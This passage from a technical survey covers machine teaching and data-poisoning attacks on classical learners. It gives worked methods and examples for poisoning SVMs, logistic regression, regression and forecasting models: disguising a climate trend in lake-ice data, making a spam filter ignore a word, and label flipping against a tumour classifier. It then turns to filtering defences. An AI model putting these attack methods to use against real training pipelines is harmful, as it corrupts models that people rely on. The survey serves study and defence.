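Liu and Zhu worked out the teaching dimension for ridge regression, the soft-margin SVM and logistic regression, assuming the teacher may construct any item. It depends on whether the learner has an offset $b$, and on whether the teacher wants the exact parameters or, for a classifier, only the right decision boundary. In the table, $w^*$ is the target weight vector, $\lambda$ multiplies half the squared length of the weight vector in the learner's objective, and $\tau$ is a constant of about 0.28. The SVM and logistic entries for exact parameters with an offset are correct up to rounding.

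| Target | Ridge regression | SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parameters, no offset | 1 | $\lceil \lambda \lVert w^* \rVert^2 \rceil$ | $\lceil \lambda \lVert w^* \rVert^2 / \tau \rceil$ |
| Exact parameters, with offset | 2 | $2\lceil \lambda \lVert w^* \rVert^2 / 2 \rceil$ | $2\lceil \lambda \lVert w^* \rVert^2 / 2\tau \rceil$ |
| Boundary only, no offset | – | 1 | 1 |
| Boundary only, with offset | – | 2 | 2 |

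None of these numbers depends directly on the number of features, because the penalty sets the weights to zero in every direction orthogonal to the training inputs. Without the penalty, one example would determine the weights in only one direction, and least squares in $d$ dimensions would need $d$ examples.

The proof for the SVM without an offset takes only a few lines. At the optimum, the pull of the penalty must balance the pull of the examples:

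$$\lambda w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, y_i x_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is the weight $\alpha_i$ of the previous section divided by its cap, so it lies between 0 and 1. Taking the inner product of both sides with $w^*$ gives

$$\lambda \lVert w^* \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, y_i (x_i \cdot w^*).$$

No term on the right can exceed 1. If $y_i(x_i \cdot w^*)$ is greater than 1, the example lies beyond the margin and $g_i$ is zero; otherwise, the term is at most 1 because $g_i$ is at most 1. So the teacher needs at least $\lambda \lVert w^* \rVert^2$ examples. That number, rounded up to a whole number $n$, is enough if the teacher uses $n$ copies of the point $(\lambda/n)\,w^*$, all labeled positive. The copies satisfy the balance equation, and the SVM has only one optimum, so it returns $w^*$.

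Moving the examples further away doesn't help this teacher. A distant point on its correct side has no weight, and one on the wrong side pulls the learned vector away from the target. The margin is $2/\lVert w^* \rVert$ wide, so halving it doubles $\lVert w^* \rVert$ and quadruples the number of examples needed. If only the boundary matters, the teacher can aim for a shorter vector in the same direction, and one example is enough.

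The same argument applies to logistic regression, but each term can contribute at most 0.28, so the teacher needs about 3.6 times as many examples as for the SVM. Doubling $\lambda$ roughly doubles the count for both classifiers, which partly quantifies the earlier remark that regularisation limits the influence of data. However, these teachers supply the whole training set, while a poisoner usually has to outweigh existing clean data.

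Exact teaching may cost more than it is worth. In *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013), Zhu let the teacher trade the learner's future loss against the teacher's effort. The general form of this problem is

$$\min_D \; \text{risk}\big(\hat\theta(D)\big) + \eta\,\text{cost}(D),$$

where $\eta$ sets the price of effort. The cost can be the number of examples, or something like the mental strain each one puts on a human student. Zhu's learners were Bayesian ones that update a probability distribution over models, and the paper gives an approximate algorithm for those that depend on the data only through a few summary totals. The constrained version, with the lowest cost that keeps the risk within a limit, includes the teaching dimension as a special case.

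### Collusion between teacher and learner

The learners so far treat a teacher's examples like any other data. A learner designed to learn from a teacher can need fewer examples. In the class of single items plus the empty concept, a teacher whose target is a single item would show that item as a positive example. The learner can therefore infer the empty concept from any negative example, which reduces the worst case from $m$ examples to one.

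Taken too far, this becomes cheating. If the teacher and learner number the items and concepts in advance and agree that the third item stands for the third concept, and so on, one example is enough to teach any concept. Goldman and Mathias (1996) proposed the most widely accepted rule against such collusion. All labels must be correct for the target concept, and a learner that identifies the concept from its teaching set must still do so after receiving any additional correctly labeled examples. The numbering scheme breaks the second condition. If the learner receives the third and fifth items with labels that fit both the third and fifth concepts, it can't tell which concept the teacher meant.

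Several models of teaching satisfy the rule. *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes* (Chen, Cheng and Tang, 2016) analyses recursive teaching, in which the teacher and learner put the concepts in order and each concept's teaching set only has to distinguish it from those later in the order. They can work out the order separately by repeatedly listing and removing the concepts that are easiest to teach among those that remain. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set under the best order. In preference-based teaching, the learner has a fixed ranking and returns the highest-ranked concept that fits the examples. The recursive and preference-based teaching dimensions are equal for finite classes, and the preference-based model also handles many infinite ones.

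Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, found that no-clash teaching uses the fewest examples possible under Goldman and Mathias's rule. Two concepts clash if each is consistent with the other's teaching set. The no-clash dimension is the smallest possible size of the largest teaching set when no two concepts clash. For example, the concepts {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1} can be taught with the positive examples 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The example 1 fits both {1, 2} and {4, 1}, but these concepts don't clash because the teaching example for {4, 1} is 4, which doesn't fit {1, 2}. None of the other pairs clash either, so the no-clash dimension is 1.

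Preference-based teaching needs two examples here. These single examples would work only if the learner ranked {1, 2} above {4, 1}, {4, 1} above {3, 4}, {3, 4} above {2, 3}, and {2, 3} above {1, 2}, but that ranking is circular. No other choice of single examples works, because each label on each item fits exactly two of the four concepts.

No collusion-free method can do better, because it cannot allow two concepts to clash. If they did, their combined teaching sets would consist of true examples of both, and the rule would require the learner to return both concepts, which is impossible. Conversely, if no concepts clash, the learner can search the data for a complete teaching set whose concept fits all the other examples, and at most one concept will qualify.

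When the class contains every subset of $m$ items, preference-based teaching needs $m$ examples, while no-clash teaching needs half as many, rounded up. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs and NC-Teaching* studies how large the gap between the recursive and no-clash dimensions can get, and constructs a family of classes whose recursive dimension grows logarithmically.

#### Is teaching ever harder than the VC dimension suggests?

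The collusion-free dimensions can also be compared with the VC dimension $d$, which governs how many random examples a learner needs. If the recursive dimension is bounded in terms of $d$, classes with a low VC dimension are always easy to teach to a cooperative learner. Chen and colleagues proved the first bound that depends only on $d$, but it grows exponentially with $d$. Later work reduced it to about $39d^2$, which also bounds the no-clash dimension. Whether the bound can be made proportional to $d$ is an open problem. The recursive dimension can exceed $d$, since Chen and colleagues used a satisfiability solver to find a class of 100 concepts with VC dimension 3 and recursive dimension 5.

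Nobody has found a class whose no-clash dimension exceeds its VC dimension. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, March 2026) claims to prove that no finite class does. The proof builds teaching sets of $d$ examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension, and relies on a lemma that in every finite class, some set of $d$ labelled items fits exactly one concept. Warmuth's class, a known example, contradicts this lemma. It has ten concepts on five items, given by all rotations of the label patterns 00011 and 01011. Its VC dimension is 2, but every way of labelling two of the items fits either no concept or at least two.

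The lemma's failure undermines the proof but doesn't refute the theorem, since Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that Warmuth's class has no-clash dimension 2. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, October 2026) still listed the general question as open. It proved the inequality for one family, in which the items are the points of a network that can be drawn without crossing lines, and each concept consists of a point and its neighbours. Two examples always suffice for this family, down from five in *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney, 2026). However, deciding whether one example is enough for a given selection of these concepts is NP-complete.

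### Honest teachers with aims of their own

Goldman and Mathias's rule forbids false labels, but the ridge-regression teacher depended on one. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must label every item as the target model would, from a lying teacher, who may attach any label to any item. The SVM's mirror-image points are honest. An honest teacher can never teach ridge regression a nonzero slope exactly, because with true labels the learner returns

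$$\hat\theta = \theta^* \,\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda},$$

which is always closer to zero than $\theta^*$. More examples, or more distant ones, reduce the error but don't remove it.

An honest teacher's labels agree with the teacher's target, whereas a clean-label attacker wants a model that disagrees with the correct labels. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studies a legal version of the attacker's problem. A litigator chooses which cases to bring before a high court, which decides each one by its own fixed rule. A lower court then learns from those precedents how to decide new cases. The litigator knows the high court's rule and the lower court's learning method but can't influence the high court's verdicts, and wants the lower court to follow a different rule from the high court's.

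In the simplest version, each case is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the lower court uses the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the verdict of the most similar precedent. Suppose the high court finds for the plaintiff below 0.3 and for the defendant above 0.3, and the litigator wants the dividing line at 0.4. The litigator brings a case at 0.2, which the plaintiff wins, and another at 0.6, which the plaintiff loses. The lower court's dividing line is halfway between them, at 0.4, so the lower court will decide every case between 0.3 and 0.4 differently from the high court, even though both precedents are correct.

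A litigator who picks cases one at a time, always taking the one that helps most right away, can make this plan fail. In the model, a lower court without precedents finds for every plaintiff, which matches the litigator's wishes on 40% of the line. After any one losing case, it finds against every plaintiff, which matches on 60%, so all losing cases look equally good. But if the litigator chooses one at 0.45, the dividing line can no longer go above 0.375, the midpoint between that case and the weakest case a plaintiff could still win, at 0.3. In other configurations, any one case alone makes the result worse for the litigator, while several together achieve the goal exactly.

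A litigator can even benefit from losing a case they wanted to win. Suppose the high court finds for plaintiffs below 0.9 and against those above, and the litigator wants the opposite everywhere. If the litigator brings a case at 0.95 and loses, the lower court finds against every plaintiff, and its agreement with the litigator rises from 10% to 90%.

Real litigators can only bring disputes that exist, so Dutz and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for finding the best selection from a finite pool of cases on the line. They also consider a lower court that uses an SVM. They call the model highly stylised and don't claim that it describes American courts. It is more convincing as an account of clean-label poisoning, such as the malware uploads mentioned earlier.

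A teacher can also improve learning just by removing examples from a training set. *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) considers a teacher who is given a random, correctly labelled training set and can only select a subset of it. Super-teaching occurs when the learner does better after training on the subset than on the full set. For a hard-margin SVM learning a threshold, training on all $n$ items gives an error of order $1/n$. If the teacher instead selects, from roughly $n^2/4$ pairs of one negative and one positive item, the pair whose midpoint is closest to the true threshold, the error falls to order $1/n^2$.

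Averages behave similarly. The mean of $n$ draws from a bell curve misses the true centre by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the single draw closest to the centre typically misses it by about $1/n$. The best subset of $k$ draws has an error of order $1/n^k$. The teacher must already know the right answer to choose the subset, so this method can't be used to learn something new from data. Someone who wanted to teach a wrong answer could choose a subset in the same way, and every item in it would be genuine. Ma and colleagues proved their guarantees only for these two learners. For others, they searched for good subsets with a general optimisation solver and found them in both regression and classification problems.

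## The 2015 framework that treats the attacker as a teacher

Unlike most of the teachers in the previous section, a poisoner usually starts from data that other people collected, and every change takes work or risks detection. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) built these two facts into the teaching problem and gave a general method for solving it when the learner meets certain mathematical conditions. Earlier attacks had mostly relied on rules of thumb, with no common framework.

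### Risk plus effort

Like the teacher in Zhu's 2013 paper, Mei and Zhu's attacker minimises a risk plus a cost. The risk is the attacker risk $R_A$ from the first section, and the cost is the attacker effort $E_A$, which measures how much the attacker has changed the data. With $D'$ for the altered version of the training set $D$, and $O_L$ for the learner's objective, the attacker solves

$$\min_{D' \in \mathcal{B}(D)} \; R_A\big(\hat\theta(D')\big) + E_A(D', D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta(D') = \arg\min_\theta O_L(D', \theta).$$

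The constraint is the victim's ordinary training, which goes ahead as usual because the victim doesn't know about the changes. This is the bilevel problem from the first section with a term for effort added. Each part has a counterpart in teaching:

| Part | For the attacker | For the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat\theta(D')$ | The model the victim trains | What the student learns |
| $R_A$ | Distance from the model the attacker wants | Distance from the goal of the lesson |
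| $E_A$ | Amount of tampering | Length or difficulty of the lesson |
| $\mathcal{B}(D)$ | Data sets the attacker can produce | Lessons the teacher can give |
| $D$ | The victim's existing data | Usually nothing |

Mei and Zhu consider an attacker who wants to avoid detection, and so makes few changes to the data and wants a model that stays close to the original except for the change the attack is meant to achieve. In a companion report, *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), they call an attack with a specific target model "attractive". In a "repulsive" attack, the attacker only wants the model to be far from what it would otherwise have been.

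The framework was also useful to teachers. Machine teaching had focused on human students, with the teacher assuming some model of how people learn. In an experiment Zhu described in a 2015 talk, people who studied a computed training set classified 72.5% of test items correctly, compared with 69.8% for people who studied randomly drawn examples. But the methods for computing such training sets worked only for very specific kinds of learner, such as the Bayesian ones in Zhu's 2013 paper. A method that solves the attacker's problem for SVMs and regressions also solves the teacher's problem for them.

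### How the model responds to a change in the data

The 2012 attack computed how a trained SVM responds when one point moves slightly. Mei and Zhu's method does the same for a broad class of learners. There is usually no formula for the trained model, but there is a condition that it satisfies. For a learner with a convex objective and no constraints, the KKT conditions say only that the slope of the objective is zero:

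$$F(D', \theta) = \nabla_\theta O_L(D', \theta) = 0.$$

If the data change slightly, $F$ moves away from zero, and the model has to move by exactly enough to bring it back. The implicit function theorem turns this into a formula, provided that $F$ is smooth and the matrix $\partial F/\partial\theta$ has an inverse:

$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial D'} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial D'}.$$

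When the learner has constraints, as the standard SVM does, $F$ also contains the other KKT equations, and the attacker solves for the constraint weights along with the model.

The ridge-regression student from the previous section makes a simple test. With a single example $(x, y)$, its condition is $(x^2 + \lambda)\theta - xy = 0$, so the formula gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial y} = \frac{x}{x^2 + \lambda}.$$

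At $x = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, this is one half. A label of 2 produced a slope of 1, so raising the label by 2 should raise the slope to 2, as the teacher found.

The chain rule then gives the slope of the attacker's whole objective, and the attacker moves the data a short way downhill:

$$D'_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(D'_t - \kappa_t \big[\, R_A\text{'s slope through } \hat\theta \;+\; \nabla_{D'} E_A \,\big]\Big).$$

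Here $\kappa_t$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ moves the result to the nearest data set the attacker is allowed to produce. The attacker then retrains the model on the new data and repeats the step. Mei and Zhu print a plus sign in front of the slope, which would raise the objective the attacker wants to lower. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) uses the same method with the correct sign.

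### SVMs and logistic regression

In Mei and Zhu's SVM attack, the attacker can change every feature of every training example but none of the labels. The risk is half the squared distance between the learned weight vector $w$ and a target $w^*$. The effort is $\eta/2$ times the sum of all squared feature changes, where $\eta$ is the weight on effort. As before, the KKT conditions give $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$. Mei and Zhu conclude from this that moving a support vector $x_i$ by a small amount moves $w$ by $\alpha_i y_i$ times that amount, while moving any other point has no effect.

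This leaves out how the weights of the points on the edge of the margin readjust when one point moves, which the 2012 derivation included. In the four-point example from the section on the 2012 attack, Mei and Zhu's formula predicts that moving the poisoned point from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers $w$ from 0.5 to 0.4, but $w$ stays at 0.5 because the two margin points hold it there. An inaccurate direction can still lead to a useful attack, since the attacker retrains the SVM after every step and sees the real result.

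Mei and Zhu also state that this SVM attack is a convex problem, so descent could not get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global, and they cite Mei and Zhu (2014), a longer technical report with the same title, for the proof. But the problem can't be convex for every target. One counterexample has a positive example at 3 and a negative one at −3, with $C = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and a target weight of 0, and an attacker who moves the two points symmetrically to $x$ and $-x$. The SVM's weight is small when the points are far apart, and also when they nearly coincide. The objective the attacker minimizes is 0.06 at $x = 3$, rises to 1.03 at $x = 0.7$, and falls to 0.09 at $x = 0$, which is impossible for a convex function.

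For logistic regression the calculation is exact, apart from the offset, which the derivation holds fixed. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the current model gives to the correct label of example $i$. Each example pulls on $w$ with strength $1 - p_i$. The response to moving example $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_i} = H^{-1}\Big[(1 - p_i)\, y_i I - p_i(1 - p_i)\, x_i w^\top\Big], \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_k p_k(1 - p_k)\, x_k x_k^\top.$$

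The first term in the brackets is the direct pull of the example in its new position. The second accounts for the model becoming more or less confident about it, which changes how hard it pulls. The penalty $\lambda$ guarantees that $H$ has an inverse. (Mei and Zhu's formula for $H$ has the attacker's price of effort in that place by mistake.)

### Flattening a line by hand

Least squares is simple enough that the attacker does not need gradient descent. Suppose the learner fits a straight line to four points with $x = -3, -1, 1, 3$ and $y = 3, 1, -1, -3$. The points lie on a line with slope −1. The attacker can change only the $y$ values and wants the fitted line to be flat.

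With $\bar x$ for the mean of the $x$ values and $S = \sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2$, the fitted slope is

$$\hat\beta = \sum_i \frac{x_i - \bar x}{S}\, y_i.$$

Here $\bar x = 0$ and $S = 20$. Points near the ends have more leverage, so adding 1 to the last $y$ raises the slope by 3/20, while adding 1 to the third raises it by only 1/20.

The attacker's best strategy depends on how effort is measured. If effort is the sum of squared changes, a second unit of change at the same point takes three times as much effort as the first, so it is better to spread the changes out. The best attack changes each point in proportion to its leverage, $\delta_i = -\hat\beta\,(x_i - \bar x)$, which here is $(-3, -1, 1, 3)$. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, a unit of change takes the same effort at every point, so the attacker changes only a point with the most leverage. Here, changing one end point by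 $20/3 \approx 6.67$ is enough.

| | $x=-3$ | $x=-1$ | $x=1$ | $x=3$ | Squared cost | Absolute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original $y$ | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | – | – |
| Best under squared cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Best under absolute cost | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3.67 | 44.4 | 6.67 |

Both attacks require a flat line. If the attacker instead trades risk against effort, with a risk of $\hat\beta^2/2$ and an effort of $\eta/2$ times the squared changes, the best attack removes only a fraction $1/(1 + 20\eta)$ of the slope. At $\eta = 0.05$, it halves the slope to −0.5. The sign in the update matters because a first step of size 1 changes the slope from −1 to −0.95 with the minus sign, but to −1.05, farther from flat, with the printed plus.

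Mei and Zhu tested both versions on the Wisconsin State Climatology Office's counts of how many days Lake Mendota was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the counts has a slope of −0.1, a loss of about ten frozen days per century. The attacker's goal was to hide this warming trend. Both attacks flattened the line, but the one using squared effort changed every year's count a little, while the one using absolute effort changed only the last year's count, by a lot.

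By the formulas above, if the slope is exactly −0.1, the first attack changes no year by more than five days, while the second has to add about 172 days to a single year. Anyone checking the record would notice the second attack. The first is very hard to detect because it rotates the whole record about its midpoint and leaves each year's distance from the fitted line unchanged.

### Wine and spam

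For the SVM, Mei and Zhu used a data set of 1,600 wines, each with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score. They split the scores at 5 to get two classes. Their hypothetical attacker wants to make it look as if only alcohol matters for quality. To get a target model, they relabelled the wines by whether their alcohol content was above average and trained a second SVM on those labels. They compared their attack with a naive one that moves each wine to the nearest point where its hinge loss under the target model is zero.

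The logistic-regression attack used Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers, most of them word and character frequencies. The attacker wants the filter to ignore the word "credit", which is a useful sign of spam. The target model was trained on a copy of the data with the frequency of "credit" set to zero in every email. That copy also served as the baseline attack, since training on it produces the target.

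| Data | Learner | Attacker's goal | Effort, optimised | Effort, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | SVM | Only alcohol seems to matter | 370 | 515 |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | Ignore "credit" | 232 | 390 |

All four attacks brought the attacker risk to about zero, so the optimised ones produced the same model with 28% and 41% less effort. In the wine data, the optimised attack mostly changed the alcohol values, raising them in good wines. In the email data, it lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate mail so that the two uses cancelled out, which took less effort than removing the word from every email.

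The baselines in these comparisons are fairly weak, and the effort numbers are hard to interpret on their own. Under Mei and Zhu's definition, with $\eta = 0.1$, an effort of 370 would mean that the typical wine moved by about two standard deviations in total. If they computed effort that way, the attack made smaller changes to the data than the naive one did, but the changes were still not small.

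### Who could carry out such an attack?

Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, the training data and even the setting of $C$. They call knowledge of the learner a strong assumption but defend it as a starting point, much as Biggio and colleagues did with theirs in 2012. A teacher can often get this knowledge more easily, since a cooperative student may be willing to reveal its learning method.

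Convexity of the learner's problem matters because without it, the KKT conditions also hold at models that training would never reach, so the attacker may be computing the response of the wrong model. The attacker must also invert a matrix with a row for each model parameter, which is easy with 57 features but infeasible for a large neural network without approximations. Poisoning has become a standard test problem for methods that approximate this inversion. For example, *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) includes an attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. The computation needed to solve the bilevel problem has also kept cruder attacks attractive, as *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes.

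Even with a convex learner, the attacker's problem is generally not convex, so gradient descent may not find the "optimal" attack named in the title. Only the least-squares solutions are guaranteed to be globally optimal. Finding the global optimum for other learners takes different methods, such as those in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026).

The attacks also require changes that can be arbitrarily small. The general formulation allows a limit on the number of altered items, but such a limit has no gradient to follow. In all three experiments, the attacker could instead edit any number of existing examples. This fits someone inside the organisation, or a company that reports its own figures, better than a stranger who sends emails to a spam filter and can add data but not change anyone else's. Regression attacks of this kind are still used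 as test cases. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker changes the responses of real data points, within a total budget, to maximise the model's loss on a clean validation set.

### Looking where an attacker would look

Mei and Zhu didn't test any defence, but they argued against one obvious candidate, robust learning. In the sense they discuss, robust learning trains a model to work even if someone tampers with its future inputs. It prepares for the worst inputs within some distance of the training data, so it assumes that the training data are clean. If the data are already poisoned, the method protects against further changes to poisoned examples. Mei and Zhu expected the resulting model to be very insensitive, because it has to guard against tampering twice over, and they left combining the two kinds of defence as an open problem.

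They suggested that a defender could work out the best attack and have analysts check the items it would alter. These would be the years at the ends of the lake record, the legitimate emails with unusually many mentions of "credit", and the good wines with very high alcohol.

This works well if the defender correctly guesses the attacker's goal and how the attacker measures effort. In the lake example, an analyst who expects the attacker to minimise absolute effort will look at 1900 and 2000, but an attacker who minimises squared effort changes those years by only five days each. To catch that attack, the analyst would need another copy of the record to compare with.

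### Topics and forecasts

The framework soon spread to other kinds of model, including latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which sorts unlabelled documents into topics and describes each topic by its common words. In *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Mei and Zhu (2015) asked how an attacker could make LDA show an analyst the topics the attacker wants while changing the documents as little as possible. They again wrote the attack as a bilevel problem and solved it by descent with implicit functions, which finds a local optimum. The later paper *EvaLDA* attacks an already trained model by altering individual documents before the model analyses them, and proves that finding the best alteration is NP-hard.

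Forecasting is a natural target because people make money from other people's forecasts. An autoregressive model predicts the next value in a series as a weighted sum of the last few. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) gives the example of a forecaster who multiplies yesterday's value by 0.5 and subtracts 0.6 times the value from the day before that. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.4. Feeding that forecast back in gives −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. An attacker who can misreport Monday's and Tuesday's values can change all three forecasts.

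The attacker minimises the distance between these forecasts and a target series, plus the effort of the attack. Some targets can't be reached whatever the attacker reports. In the example, no report can produce 1, 10 and 10, because a 1 followed by a 10 always leads to a forecast of 4.4. For the targets and limits they consider, Alfeld and colleagues get a convex problem that standard software solves exactly. An attacker with a network of hijacked computers, for example, can add fake visits to a website, up to a daily limit, but can't remove real ones. A paper mill can raise its electricity use by turning on heaters or lower it by cutting production, but either change costs it money.

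They tested the attack on US natural gas prices from 2014, with a model that used the last five values to forecast the next ten. One attacker wanted peaks on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips on the same days. Both could only raise past values, by a total of 0.1. The first attacker produced both peaks, while the second got the later dip but largely missed the earlier one. Without those limits, the second attacker could have produced the earlier dip as well.

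The model here is already trained and only its inputs change, so this isn't poisoning as defined in this report, despite the paper's title. In a 2019 paper, Alfeld and colleagues moved the attack to training time, where it is harder to compute. Suppose a buyer forecasts a company's quarterly profit from its profits in the previous two quarters. When the buyer turns the past figures into training examples, the third quarter's profit is the answer in one example and an input in the next two. A seller who moves a sale from one quarter to another therefore changes inputs and answers together, which the earlier regression attacks couldn't handle.

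They dealt with this by splitting the calculation in two. One part is how the model changes with the training examples, which comes from the KKT conditions as before, and the other is how the examples change with the original series. The chain rule multiplies the two. An attacker can then combine any learner with any preparation of the data, as long as both are smooth, without deriving everything again.

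Alfeld and colleagues experimented on artificial series of 100 values, measuring loss as half the squared distance between the learned and the target model. For the nearest group of targets, the loss was 0.84 before any attack. A change to the series with a total length of 0.25 lowered the average loss to 0.39, but allowing a change up to eight times as long lowered it only to 0.29. They doubted that local optima explained why more distant targets were so much harder to reach, and had no other explanation.

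An attacker targeting forecasts may also have to act as events unfold and be unable to edit earlier values. *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) treats this case as a control problem, in which the attacker keeps nudging the environment so that the forecasts follow a chosen path.

### Choosing from a finite list

An attacker who can only flip labels or pick items from a pool has no gradient to follow. Mei and Zhu's companion report handles two such cases with submodular functions, which have diminishing returns, meaning that adding an item to a larger collection never helps more than adding it to a smaller one. Finding the best collection within a budget is NP-hard in general, but a greedy method that keeps adding the item with the most gain per unit of cost is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{e}$, or about 39%, of the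 best possible value.

The guarantee needs one more step than the report describes. Suppose the budget is 10, one item gains 2 and uses 1 unit of the budget, and another gains 10 and uses all 10 units. The greedy method takes the first item because it gains more per unit, then has too little budget left for the second, so it gets a fifth of the best value. Keeping the better of the greedy result and the best single item fixes this.

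In the label-flipping attack, the attacker has a target model $h^*$, and each flip uses a set amount of the attacker's budget. The gain from flipping a label is how much the flip lowers the target model's loss on that example. For logistic regression, this simplifies to $-y_i h^*(x_i)$, which is largest for the labels that most strongly contradict the target model's predictions. The gain from one flip doesn't depend on the others, so choosing the flips with the largest total gain that fit within the budget is a knapsack problem.

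The simplicity comes from dropping the inner problem. Mei and Zhu measure how well the target model fits the altered labels, without working out which model the victim would train on them. They acknowledge that a good fit makes the learner more likely to reach the target but doesn't guarantee it. ALFA, the 2012 label-flipping attack, at least includes a retrained classifier in its calculations. Mei and Zhu compared their attack only with random flips because, they wrote, they knew of no earlier work on label flips, although their reference list includes the ALFA paper.

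On 699 breast tumour samples with nine features, the attacker wanted to reverse the sign of one feature's weight, which a doctor might read as evidence about the disease. The attacker's label flips moved that weight towards its target much faster than random flips did, and no other weight changed by more than 0.2. However, the attacker had a generous budget. If each flip used the average amount, the budget would allow about 127 flips, or 18% of the data.

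The second attack targets the nearest-neighbour classifier, which the lower court used in the litigation example. The attacker picks real items from a pool and adds them to the training set, all with a positive label. Each added item captures the test items that are now closest to it. If one item would capture 10 test items and another would capture 8, with 5 in common, adding both captures 13. Such overlaps make the total submodular.

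Mei and Zhu let the attacker add 40 images, less than 1% of the data, to a training set for telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The greedy method chose 40 images of 7s and labelled them as 1s. It avoided unusual 7s, which have few neighbours to affect, and 7s from the most crowded regions, where every image already has correctly labelled images nearby. The chosen images were spread loosely over the whole range of 7s. The attack did far better than random choices, though it changed the classifier's answer on fewer than 5% of the validation images. The effect was larger on hotel reviews, where 40 documents were about 2% of the training data.

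Neither case covers an attacker who alters discrete inputs, such as the words in a text or the codes in a medical record. Moving a diagnosis code a tenth of the way towards another code means nothing, and rounding the result of a gradient descent step may undo its effect. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) therefore builds poisoned text with an iterative search. *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) still uses gradients, but only to narrow down which features to consider.

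The method starts with the training examples most similar to the item whose prediction the teacher wants to change. It makes altered copies of them, using the slope of the model to shortlist features and a separate measure to choose the best changes. The teacher adds the copies to the training set, retrains the model, and repeats this until the prediction changes. Adding a few examples per round worked better than adding many, because the teacher could adjust each round to the results of the previous one. With the better of two scoring measures and the smallest rounds tested, the teacher had to add examples equal to 1.2% of the data for health records and 5.7% for malware to change the prediction for one item.

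Wu and colleagues also used the method to correct mistakes. The teacher picks a group of misclassified items and adds examples until the model gets them all right. On the malware data this took only 0.13% of added examples, though part of the difference from the attack comes from using smaller rounds.

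## Filtering the data: guarantees for linear classifiers and attacks that defeat them

Mei and Zhu wanted analysts to inspect the items that an attacker would be most likely to alter. Nobody can do that for a system that receives thousands of messages a day, so defenders often use data sanitisation, in which a program discards unusual items before training. This stops the crudest attacks, because a single point very far from the rest can change a linear classifier almost without limit but is also easy to spot. It is less clear how much damage an attacker can do with points that pass the filter. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated an approximate upper limit on this damage for linear classifiers. A year later, the same researchers built attacks that got past five common filters.

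### Spheres and slabs

In the 2017 setting, the attacker adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned points to $n$ clean examples and can't alter the clean ones. The attacker knows the clean data and the defender's method. The defender keeps only the points inside a permitted region $\mathcal{F}$ and trains on those. Two filters define the region, both using the centroid $\mu_y$, the average position of the examples in class $y$:

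$$\text{sphere: } \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert \le r_y, \qquad \text{slab: } |(x - \mu_y)\cdot(\mu_y - \mu_{-y})| \le s_y.$$

The sphere filter removes points that are too far from their class's centroid in any direction. The slab filter measures the distance only along the line between the two centroids.

The slab matters most when there are many features. If each of 784 features varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary example is about $\sqrt{784} = 28$ away from its class centroid, so the sphere needs a radius of about 28 to keep the genuine data. An attacker could then place a point 28 standard deviations out along the line through the two class centroids. The slab filter would remove this point, because genuine examples rarely go beyond 3 standard deviations in that direction.

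### An upper limit on the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues made the attacker's bilevel problem tractable by measuring the attacker's success with the learner's own objective, the training loss. With enough data and a suitable penalty, a model's loss on future data is close to its average loss on the clean training data. Adding the loss on the poisoned points can only make that number larger, because no loss is negative. The worst case is therefore at most about

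$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}} \; \min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_c \cup D_p} \ell(\theta; x, y),$$

where $D_c$ is the clean data and $D_p$ the poison.

Here the attacker moves first and the learner responds. If we swap the minimum and the maximum, the attacker gets to see the model before choosing the data. This can only help the attacker, so the result is at least $M$. It is also much easier to compute, since the best attack on a fixed model just repeats the permitted point with the highest loss:

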